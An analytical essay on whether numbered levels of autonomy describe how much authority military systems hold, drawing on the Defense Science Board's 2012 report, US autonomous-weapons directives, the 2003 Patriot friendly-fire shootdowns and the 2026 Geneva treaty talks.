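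The targeting experiment suggests that people check an aid less as it becomes more reliable. If so, they may catch a much smaller share of errors when errors occur only once in several months. A session of an hour or two can't easily test this without making errors unrealistically common.

In the civil air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students resolved fewer of the conflicts that the automation had missed when they were more tired than usual. They resolved more when they trusted the automation more than usual. This is surprising if trust makes people complacent, but people may trust a system more when they are coping well. Neither relationship depended on the degree of automation. If the same holds for military operators, shorter shifts might help them catch errors at any level of automation.

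### Does a recommendation make errors harder to catch?

Both targeting experiments suggest that the stage of automation matters, at least for people new to the task. That seems to support the boundary the 2014 team proposed between analysing a situation and choosing an action. But the harmful recommendations in Crocoll and Coury's experiment concerned what a target was, which is arguably analysis. And in the space-capsule experiment, the stage made little difference to how often students followed wrong diagnoses.

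These results fit better with another difference between the aids, which is whether they gave a single answer. The space-capsule aids all gave one diagnosis, whereas the information aid in the battlefield experiment left the options unranked. Errors may be harder to catch once software picks one answer, whether that answer is about the situation or what to do. The stage may still matter, as the icing experiment with pilots suggests.

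An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing four aids for the same targeting task.

| | Leaves the options open | Singles out an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | "Launcher, lorry or decoy", with the evidence for each | "Launcher" |
| Action | An unranked list of units that could attack | "Attack with artillery" |

People should miss more errors with the aids in the bottom row if the stage matters, and more with the aids on the right if singling out an answer matters. In the second case, an army that restricts its software to analysis but lets it announce "launcher" without showing the alternatives may gain little protection. None of the experiments described here compared all four aids.

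None of these experiments tested serving crews on their own equipment with an error they had no reason to expect. The drone experiment allowed up to 30 seconds for a veto, but nobody varied that limit to find out how long people need to catch a mistake. The participants also worked alone. A real targeting decision may pass through several people, who could catch one another's errors or each assume that somebody else had checked.

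## Why did Pentagon advisers recommend abandoning levels of autonomy?

In the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of academics, engineers and retired officers recommended that the Department of Defense stop using levels of autonomy. It argued that the levels draw attention away from the work that people and software share. For example, a drone crew answers to a team leader, who answers to a commander, and software may help each of them with different work.

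The task force reviewed many studies of levels of autonomy that the Department had funded. It judged them "not particularly helpful" to designers, and even counter-productive.

### What the task force objected to

The Defense Science Board's main complaint was that levels make planners focus on the computer instead of what people and computers can do together. If a drone programme aims for "a level 6 drone", engineers can meet the goal by adding functions to the drone, even if the crew can't use them. If it aims for "a crew that can search 100 square kilometres in an hour", they can improve the software, the screens or the training, whichever helps most. According to the Board, goals based on levels had led to brittle designs, which work well in expected conditions but break down outside them. The armed services then had to add people to compensate.

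Levels also suggest that autonomy comes in discrete steps, each harder to build than the last. The task force instead saw a continuum, from human control of every decision to broad supervision of a computer that handles many functions. A higher level isn't necessarily harder to build. For example, making a weapon wait for approval may take more programming than letting it fire at once, although waiting ranks as less autonomous.

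A whole vehicle usually doesn't have a single level either, as Miller's photography drone showed. The task force added that functions can run at the same time, so a drone may hold its course without help while a person decides whether to attack. The division of work can also change when the weather worsens or a new target appears, so even one number for each phase of a mission could be too few.

The task force's last objection was that planners had turned Sheridan's scale into a development roadmap, with each level as a milestone on the way to the next. The task force understood the scale as a way to describe how a person and a machine are sharing the work at a given moment. Using it as a roadmap is a bit like treating a car's gears as stages in its design, when a driver needs both first and fifth gear on the same journey.

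Sheridan later said he had never meant levels to prescribe design, which supports this reading. But the task force also blamed the levels for arguments over definitions. The services, and even groups within one service, had spent significant time and money on these arguments.

### Three ways of looking at a system

The Defense Science Board proposed replacing levels with a framework of three "views", which a programme manager would apply to the same design. In one view, the manager would identify which positions in the chain of command the software helps. The Board calls these positions cognitive echelons.

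| Position | Main responsibilities | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle or sensor operator | Move the vehicle, run its sensors and check its condition | Fly between waypoints, keep a camera on a target |
| Section or team leader | Plan the mission, change the plan and coordinate several vehicles | Suggest courses of action, notice failures |
| Mission commander | Assess the wider situation and prepare for contingencies | Match dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets |

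The task force found that the military had used autonomy mostly in the top row of this table, to control individual vehicles. Commanders' staffs still did much of the work in the bottom row by hand. A scale that rates the vehicle would not show this imbalance.

Another view covers the mission from start to finish. Software might plan the route and handle take-off, then watch for changes that make the plan obsolete, and finally sort the data and land the aircraft. For each stage, the designers have to decide which functions to assign to people, the computer or both.

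The remaining view lists five trade-offs that more autonomy can upset.

| Trade-off | What designers must balance | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best results in expected conditions against the ability to adapt | Brittleness |
| Plans | Efficiency against thoroughness | People and software keep following a wrong plan |
| Impact | Centralised against distributed action | High cost of coordination |
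| Perspectives | Local against global views | Too much data and slower decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | Breakdown of cooperation |

As an example of too much data, the task force said that the growing amount collected by Predator drones had required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. (In one list, the report swaps the descriptions of "impact" and "perspectives", which hardly helps anyone who wants to use it as a checklist.)

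Like interdependence analysis, the framework starts from the work that people and machines share. It covers a larger organisation but gives less detail about what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other.

### One trade-off worked through

Suppose the military is choosing between two route planners for a search drone. Planner A calculates the fastest possible route and finishes a normal search in 60 minutes. If something unexpected happens, the crew needs another 40 minutes to replan by hand. Planner B takes 70 minutes for a normal search but needs only five more to deal with a surprise. If p is the share of missions with a surprise, the average times in minutes are

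- planner A: 60 + 40p
- planner B: 70 + 5p

The two planners are equally fast on average when 35p = 10, which means the chance of a surprise, p, is about 29%. Planner A is faster on average if surprises are rarer than that, and planner B is faster if they are more common. Both planners choose a route and fly it without asking anyone, so they have the same level of autonomy. The fitness row at least prompts the buyer to ask what happens when the plan fails.

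But the row doesn't supply the 40 minutes or the probability of a surprise. The task force said balancing this trade-off would require "a formal measure of brittleness", along with better design guidelines. Without this measure, two buyers could fill in the row for the same drone and reach opposite conclusions.

The Defense Science Board also gives a real example, though it is less clear than the invented one. Planners had expected drones to fly 20 orbits, or patrol stations, for reconnaissance and finding targets. Demand grew to 85 orbits around the clock, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single orbit. If every orbit needed that many, the total would rise from 3,400 people to 14,450.

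The task force treats this as a sign of imbalance between optimality and resilience, because commanders left none of the new capability in reserve. That may be right, but the example mainly shows that demand grew. It doesn't show that a more adaptable drone would have needed fewer people, or that using levels of autonomy caused the shortage.

### How strong is the case?

The task force based its conclusions on briefings, a review of research and its members' judgment. It reported no experiment comparing teams that designed a system using levels of autonomy with teams that used the new framework. It called the framework a "candidate" and a starting point for further work.

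The argument against levels is also hard to check because the section that rejects them cites only a 1992 book by Sheridan and doesn't identify any of the Defense Department studies that the task force found unhelpful. Readers can't tell whether those studies used levels badly or whether levels would have been unhelpful even if used well.

Another possible cause of the brittle designs and extra staff is haste. The Defense Science Board reports that the military rushed drones into conflicts of the Iraq and Afghanistan era without enough time to work out how to use them, and that troops often first learned to use them in combat. Haste alone could explain many of the problems. To show that levels were to blame, the task force would have needed to compare programmes that used levels with equally hurried programmes that did not.

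David Woods, one of the main critics of levels, was a member of the task force, and its five trade-offs closely resemble a set that he and Robert Hoffman published in 2011. His membership doesn't weaken the task force's arguments, but it does mean that the Board is only partly independent support for Dekker and Woods.

The objection that a vehicle can operate at several levels at once is sound against a single number for the whole vehicle, but much weaker against a profile that rates each function separately, like the one from Airbus Defence and Space. The framework itself contains a rough scale of this kind, because designers can assign a function to the person, the computer or both. Although the task force rejected discrete steps, its continuum still puts human control at one end of a single line, a picture Shneiderman later criticised.

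The objection to roadmaps is the strongest, and it doesn't depend on an experiment. Even if a scale ranks two arrangements correctly, the higher one may be worse for the mission, so a military that treats each level as progress will sometimes pay for a change it should have avoided.

### The wish for more autonomy

The task force leaned toward greater military use of autonomy from the start. In March 2010 the Pentagon official who commissioned it asked for "new opportunities for more aggressive application of autonomy". Its members included people from Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems, which all sell military equipment. It concluded that the armed services were underusing the autonomous technology they already had. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* reported this conclusion as the main news when the Pentagon released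 the study.

The task force also faulted levels for reinforcing fears of "unbounded autonomy". It thought a scale ending in full automation encouraged commanders to see the computer as a rival. That might be a reason to change the vocabulary if the fears are mistaken, but it isn't evidence that levels are invalid. New vocabulary would be a disadvantage if it reassured commanders who were right to worry about what a weapon will do.

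The task force tried to reassure commanders that people supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". That is true only if supervision is defined very loosely. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, mentions Israel's Harpy drone, which since the early 1990s has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters. Once someone decides to launch it, nobody has to approve the particular radar it attacks.

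The task force should also have been more cautious about one of its proposals. Two soldiers often operated a small drone, one flying it and the other watching the video. The Defense Science Board thought that, with existing software, one part-time operator could instead manage several drones, and the software would alert the operator to objects of interest. This would require fewer people, but the operator would depend on the software to direct their attention. In one of the University of Western Australia's air traffic experiments, people who relied on highlighting to direct their attention missed far more when it failed.

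The task force did consider such dangers. It cited deaths from friendly fire as a new kind of failure in more autonomous systems, and wanted designers to look for side effects before buying anything. Its claims about costs and fears still need careful examination because it was enthusiastic about autonomy. Its arguments about single numbers and roadmaps don't depend on that enthusiasm.

### What happened to the recommendation

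The Defense Science Board put the advice even more bluntly in briefing slides: "Abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". Some Pentagon officials adopted the Board's language. In March 2015 Jon Bornstein, who led the Department's Autonomy Community of Interest, presented the group's research plans at an industry conference. In *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), he repeated the Board's definition of autonomy as a capability and its call for the three-part framework.

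The task force had objected only to roadmaps built on levels, so calling the plan a roadmap did not contradict its advice. The slides are good evidence that research managers knew the framework and were willing to present it to industry, but weak evidence that it changed any design, because a programme office could show the three views in a briefing and still write "level 4" in a contract. In a later study, the Defense Science Board examined wider barriers to the use of autonomy, including the difficulty of building trust in it.

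### Sorting weapons by the operator's role

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the best-known American policy on autonomous weapons, came out on November 21, 2012, four months after the Board's report. It sorted autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons by what the operator does, not by number. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced it on January 25, 2023, kept the same basic categories.

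| Category in the 2023 directive | Who selects the target | The operator's role after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | The operator | Keeps control over which targets or specific groups of targets the weapon engages |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | The weapon | Can step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage |
| Other autonomous weapon systems | The weapon | Need not do anything further |

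The directive treats operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, so it has two main categories, one with a subgroup, rather than the three levels of autonomy Tan describes. The 2012 version called the subgroup "human-supervised". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision also dropped "human" before "operator" in the main definition, though the revision defines an operator as a person.

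The directive avoids some of the problems the task force described because it classifies a weapon by one function, selecting and engaging targets, rather than combining all its functions into one number. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is still semi-autonomous if a person chooses what it attacks.

The supervised category also improves on level 6 of the 1978 scale, which doesn't specify how long the operator has to veto an action. Under the directive, the operator must be able to stop the weapon before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", so the time allowed depends on the weapon. This test is harder to apply than a fixed number of seconds, because somebody has to decide how much damage is unacceptable, but it ties the time limit to the harm that a veto is meant to prevent.

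This approach probably didn't come from the Board, although the timing fits. The 2023 directive doesn't include the Board's report in its reference list, and its categories leave out the echelons, mission phases and five trade-offs in the Board's framework. The purposes also differed, since the task force wanted to help people design systems, while the directive specifies which weapons need special approval.

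### When a weapon needs special approval

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The operator's role affects whether this review applies, but so do the target and the purpose. The main exemptions are for

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment
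- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

A supervised gun turret that shoots down missiles heading for a crewed ship belongs to the same category as one that fires at people approaching a base, but only the second needs the senior review. A rule based on level alone would have treated them alike, even though a mistake by the second is far more likely to kill a civilian.

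The exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. An analyst quoted by Breaking Defense said it made armed robots easier to develop, as long as they defended themselves against equipment and not people. Officials can therefore loosen the policy considerably without changing the category definitions.

These boundaries are not always easy to apply. An operator may select a "specific target group" for a semi-autonomous weapon, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank, because the weapon could then look for any tank of that model. Tan imagines a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for the individual tanks and still count as semi-autonomous.

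The two main definitions also use different tests. A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets without further intervention, but semi-autonomous if its designers or users intend it to engage only what an operator has selected. A drone that can choose targets but that the military doesn't intend to use that way seems to fit both definitions. The directive uses the intended modes of operation for the review.

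Political arguments often use a third term, "fully autonomous weapons", which the directive's glossary doesn't define. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a dispute in February and March 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which refused to remove contractual safeguards against the use of its models in such weapons. A contract using the term would have to specify whether the term covers a supervised missile defence as well as an attack drone that nobody can recall.

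### Words instead of numbers

America's allies have also stated their policies in words. The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, compares several of them. British policy from November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, call for appropriate judgment and care and for clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement at international talks on autonomous weapons.

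The American directive similarly requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Levels" has its everyday meaning here and doesn't refer to a scale. According to Tan, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment depends on the circumstances. This avoids the false precision of a number, but it gives an inspector less to check and lets two governments promise appropriate judgment while meaning very different things.

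These policies don't prevent a project team from using numbered levels in a contract or a test plan, so they aren't evidence that such levels have disappeared from military procurement. The Airbus scheme came from a defence company in 2024, twelve years after the Pentagon's advisers called such efforts a waste of time and money.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon has published the update.

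The memorandum doesn't use numbered levels either. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. Senator Ruben Gallego was more concerned about the pace of the policy rewrite. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied personnel from the risks of moving so quickly.

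Others want the update to cover more than individual weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Tan also finds it unclear where AI that plans operations and recommends actions to commanders fits in the directive's categories.

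Under the 2023 definitions, a program that recommends an attack may not be part of a weapon system. The missile that carries out the attack can still count as semi-autonomous, because an operator accepted the recommendation. This is close to the task force's 2012 complaint that a label attached to a vehicle leaves out work shared among people and software elsewhere.

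## What can an autonomy level say about how much authority a system holds?

A question about how much authority a system holds could be about its ability (what it can do unaided), its permission (what it may do without a person's prior agreement) or practice (what people actually let it decide). An infusion pump might be able to choose and deliver a drug without help, but the hospital might still require a nurse to press "confirm" before each dose. If the nurses press the button without looking, the pump decides the dose in practice. Strictly speaking, only permission is authority, and somebody can usually withdraw it.

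The 1978 scale mostly records what a system is permitted to do. Military planners who treated levels as milestones were recording what a system was able to do, and the driving levels record what the manufacturer expects of the driver. The number alone doesn't show which of these it records. It also stays the same if the people who are supposed to check the system, such as nurses, stop checking it.

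How people use a system in practice is also hard to judge from outside. A nurse who approves 98 of every 100 doses may be carefully checking a pump that is right 98% of the time, or she may be approving almost everything by habit. Her share of the decision depends on how many of the wrong doses she stops. She holds much of the decision if she stops nine in ten, but leaves much of it to the pump if she stops only one in ten.

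### The Tornado

The US Army's Patriot system, which defends against aircraft and missiles, shows how much practice can differ from what is permitted. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the launch, which is roughly level 5 on the 1978 scale. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is level 6.

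Late on March 22, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that the battery was in the mode that required approval and that the operator accepted the classification and approved the launch, so a person formally made the decision.

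The British inquiry shows how little basis the Patriot crew had for deciding whether to fire. They had about one minute, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

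They also had few ways to check the classification. Military aircraft carry a device that answers a coded signal to show they are friendly, but the Tornado's device had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second version of this check. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio relay with another battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

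The software's identification, the friend-or-foe check and the human operator all failed. Scharre describes these failures as independent, but they were closely linked. The software treated the missing friend-or-foe reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the operator relied on the software.

How much protection the operator adds depends on whether the operator's check is independent of the other two. Suppose each of the three checks fails for one aircraft in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail for one aircraft in a million. If the operator always accepts the result of the other two, the figure rises to one in 10,000. The operator then adds no protection, even though the system still can't fire without approval.

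### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On April 2, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

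With the launchers on standby, the arrangement resembled level 5, because a person had to act before anything could fire. But the normal order to ready the launchers also released the missile, and the officer either didn't know this or forgot it. That order moved the system to level 6 while a supposed target was already on the screen.

US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each one's report made the other two more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In this account people mistakenly decided to shoot, whereas in Hawley's nobody intended to. We can't tell from the autonomy level who decided, because the same equipment in the same mode fits both accounts.

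### What the investigations found

Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. It concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the Patriot's classification criteria, its crews' training and the planning of aircraft routes.

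The Army's own board criticized training more harshly. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes the board's view that the system was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training, and its criticism of "rote drills". Tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training did not reflect this. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened operators' ability to keep track of aircraft.

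Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". That fairly describes the decision to shoot at the Tornado, but it overstates the system's authority over the whole campaign. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence, although the equipment's capabilities had not changed.

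| | Ability | Permission | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, March 22 | Could detect, classify and engage a target unaided | Could fire only after an operator approved | The operator accepted the software's classification |
| F/A-18, April 2 | The same | Could fire once a launcher was ready, unless someone stopped it | Disputed: an accidental launch or a mistaken order |
| After April 2 | The same | Could fire only with specific Air Force authorisation | No further launches |

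A level based on permission would have changed across the three rows, while one based on ability would have stayed the same. That change is useful information, but no one could have foreseen the last column from a permission level.

The crews had some reason to trust the software. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. If the software misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms in addition to the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. In fact, two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft.

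The task force described the way the Army operated Patriot as "largely automatic" and recommended more operator control. That might have saved the two aircraft, but Hawley notes that there is often too little time to ask the Air Force for permission to engage a ballistic missile, so the new rule requiring permission in effect took Patriot out of the fight.

### Twelve engagements in four minutes

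The time available for each decision can matter more than the level. Suppose a missile defence system under veto control proposes 12 engagements in four minutes, and its one operator needs 60 seconds to check each proposal properly. The operator can properly check at most four of the 12. Four minutes is realistic, since slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give a flight time of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile.

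If m operators have T seconds to deal with n proposals, and each check takes c seconds, the largest share they can check is

m × T / (n × c), up to a maximum of 1.

The operator can check at most 1 × 240 / (12 × 60), or one third, of the twelve proposals, so at least eight go ahead unchecked. If the same system, still at level 6, makes one proposal an hour, the operator can check every proposal in less than 2% of the time.

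Suppose also that two of the 12 proposals are wrong, that a proper check always reveals the mistake, and that the operator picks at random which proposals to check. The table compares veto control with an arrangement in which the system waits for approval and the operator approves only the proposals they have checked. The last two columns are averages.

| Arrangement | Proposals checked | Wrong engagements | Real threats left alone |
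|---|---|---|---|
| Veto, 12 proposals in four minutes | 4 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Approval, 12 proposals in four minutes | 4 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Veto, 12 proposals at one an hour | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between levels 5 and 6 is therefore real, and it matters most when the operator can't keep up. But few operators would let six or seven real missiles through. If an operator avoids this by approving proposals without checking them, the results are those in the first row, even though the system is officially at level 5.

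Four is also an upper limit. If each proposal has its own 30-second countdown, as in the drone experiment with veto control, an operator who needs 60 seconds can't finish any check in time. Adding operators helps only if they can divide a check between them.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The rule would exempt defensive systems that have to act fast, and commanders could waive it. Inspectors could verify a five-second minimum, and it would rule out weapons that leave no time for a decision. But the crew that mistakenly shot down the Tornado had 12 times as long to decide. A minimum based on how long operators take to check a target in trials would protect more people, though it would have to differ between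 weapons.

### Goals, limits and recall

Much of a system's authority depends on choices people make before an operator sees anything. The Tornado looked hostile partly because the Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Whoever set them may have had more influence over what happened to the Tornado than the operator who approved the launch, but neither of Patriot's modes reflects the choice of criteria.

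A level also omits how much the system may do, as Miller's example of spending limits showed. For a weapon, that includes how many targets it may attack, over what area and for how long. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does address this. According to Scharre (2023), it requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with its commander's intentions, whereas an earlier version used the stronger word "ensure".

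The number of copies also matters. Scharre argued in 2016 that identical weapons in a fleet can all make the same mistake, whereas people's mistakes vary. He thinks that if the Patriot had been fully autonomous in 2003, with nobody able to halt it, it could have shot down many more friendly aircraft.

How much authority a system holds depends on how quickly somebody can withdraw its permission to act. If a weapon fires every 20 seconds and people need two minutes to notice a fault and stop the weapon, it will fire six more times. A commander who has lost contact with a weapon can't stop it, even if they have the right to.

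These omissions strengthen the case for looking at the whole process of an attack. In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to define what appropriate human judgment means at every point in the engagement, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon.

Some evidence for this approach comes from attacks in which people made the decisions. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military, found that people often misidentify targets too, so having a person at the trigger will not remove the risk to civilians. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan moved some critical decisions earlier in the targeting process, which CNA considers a more successful approach. This was not an experiment and didn't involve autonomous weapons, but it suggests that the last decision before an attack isn't always the best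 place for human judgment.

### Software that only advises a commander

Software that recommends targets or plans but can't act on them would rank at about level 3 or 4 on the 1978 scale, yet it can still shape most of the outcome. Suppose it examines 1,000 vehicles and lists 20 as possible targets, and a commander chooses five. The commander has made every decision to attack, but the software has ruled out 980 vehicles that nobody else looked at. The commander has no way of knowing whether the most dangerous vehicle was among them.

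Advice also affects how many decisions people face. Software that finds targets faster than a staff can check them creates the same problem as the 12 proposals in four minutes. The commander could refuse to approve unchecked targets, but that becomes harder if superiors expect more recommendations to lead to more strikes. Students in the battlefield experiment followed wrong advice even without such pressure.

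Two recent cases show how little the public can learn from knowing that people kept the final decision. *Hands on the Trigger* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude model in the raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, and a March 2026 Washington Post report on the use of Anthropic's AI in the American campaign against Iran. A model used in such operations might summarise intelligence, compare plans or propose targets. Even a summary, if it leaves out a nearby school, could affect a strike more than a proposed target that the staff checks carefully.

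A level given to the missile that carries out the strike would not show how much the software advising the commander influenced the decision. To find that out, investigators would need to know what the software showed the commander, what it left out, and how often the commander's decision differed from its advice. They would also need some cases in which the staff reached its own conclusion before seeing the software's. Otherwise, agreement could mean either that the staff followed the advice or that the right answer was obvious.

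### The case for a legal threshold

Levels can still be useful for setting rules. A speed limit is a good rule if faster driving is generally riskier and the police can measure speed, even though it doesn't predict which drivers will crash. A rule that no weapon may attack a person until an operator approves that particular attack could work the same way. It would draw the line between levels 5 and 6 for one function, without predicting how well operators will perform.

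Such a rule would also identify someone responsible for each attack. If a weapon fired without approval, investigators would know that someone had broken the rule, without having to show that a more careful operator would have decided differently. "Meaningful" review is closer to what people want, but it is much harder to prove or disprove that it took place.

The crew that shot down the Tornado would have complied with the rule, because an operator approved the launch. This is a reason to keep the threshold and add requirements about time, training and information. A weapon that can fire without approval may need those safeguards even more.

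Compliance is also hard to check. Patriot has both automatic and semi-automatic modes, so an inspector who sees it in semi-automatic mode can't tell how its crew will use it later. A ban on building an automatic mode would be easier to enforce, since the crew couldn't switch to it. But the crew would then lack that mode during a heavy missile attack, when even Hawley thinks a high level of automation is necessary. A rule about permission to use the mode would avoid this problem, but inspectors would need tamper-proof logs to enforce it, and armed forces may not want to share them.

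Rule-makers also need to agree on what their words mean. Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, considers the lack of a common language a major obstacle to developing autonomous weapons, and notes that people disagree on what "autonomy" means. For example, the Tornado inquiry lists "autonomous" operation of the Patriot battery as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was working without its own links to headquarters. A reader could easily take it to mean that the computer fired by itself.

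### The UN talks of November 2026

Diplomats at the United Nations face this problem on a larger scale. In November 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons, met in Geneva to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed before the conference that states negotiate a treaty, with a draft ready by 2028. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

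That wasn't enough, because the convention works by consensus. The states could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, Ziegler reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Early on November 21, after Russian objections, they settled for a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may impose no legal obligations (Bot Mutiny, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections*, 2026, summarising a Guardian report).

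The disagreement was about whether to accept binding rules, so a better scale of autonomy would probably not have changed the result. Shared terms will matter more now that states have to write a text. Even a political declaration must specify which weapons it covers, and states that want few restrictions can exploit vague wording.

The drafters could require what a level describes without citing its number, for example by requiring an operator to approve each attack on a person. That rule would still not cover software that only advises commanders. Before the conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* what a future agreement would mean for the challenges of "algorithmic warfare", and a rule that applies only at the moment of firing answers a small part of that question.

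### A better record of authority

A more useful record would list the system's permissions by function, along with the facts that determine whether people can control it. The table shows what such a record might have contained for the battery that shot down the Tornado, drawing on the findings of the later investigations.

| Entry | The battery on March 22, 2003 |
|---|---|
| What the system may do without approval | Track and classify objects, but not fire |
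| Who set its criteria, and for what | Programmers, for anti-radiation missiles worldwide |
| What it may attack | Ballistic missiles, and anti-radiation missiles in self-defence |
| Time to decide | About one minute |
| What the operator can check independently | Very little: one friend-or-foe code missing, and only a radio relay to headquarters |
| What the crew has practised | Recognising generic threats, with little on false alarms |

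The record for any weapon would need three more entries: how many attacks it may make before someone reviews its permission, who can withdraw that permission and how quickly, and how often crews catch its mistakes. For advisory software, the record should also list the options the software removes before a person sees them.

Most of these facts were available before the shootdown. A commander who saw them together might have delayed the battery's permission to fire in self-defence until its communications equipment arrived. The entry "semi-automatic" gave no reason to do so. Keeping the record current would be a burden in wartime, but a commander needs to know about changes such as a missing radio link.

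The entry on mistakes is the only direct measure of practice, and it is the hardest to fill in. The Army could plant false tracks in exercises and count how many of them crews reject. Hawley reports that training now includes incidents like those of 2003, so some of the material exists. He also reports that similar errors still occur in tests when crews meet situations they haven't trained for, so the false tracks would have to vary.

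A few trials would not be enough. A crew that catches all ten planted errors could still have a long-run miss rate of about 25%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 5%, crews would have to catch about 60 in a row. A single crew would soon learn to expect false tracks, so the Army would do better to give a few to each of many crews, across many exercises, and to record the combined result for the weapon and its training programme instead of a result for each crew.
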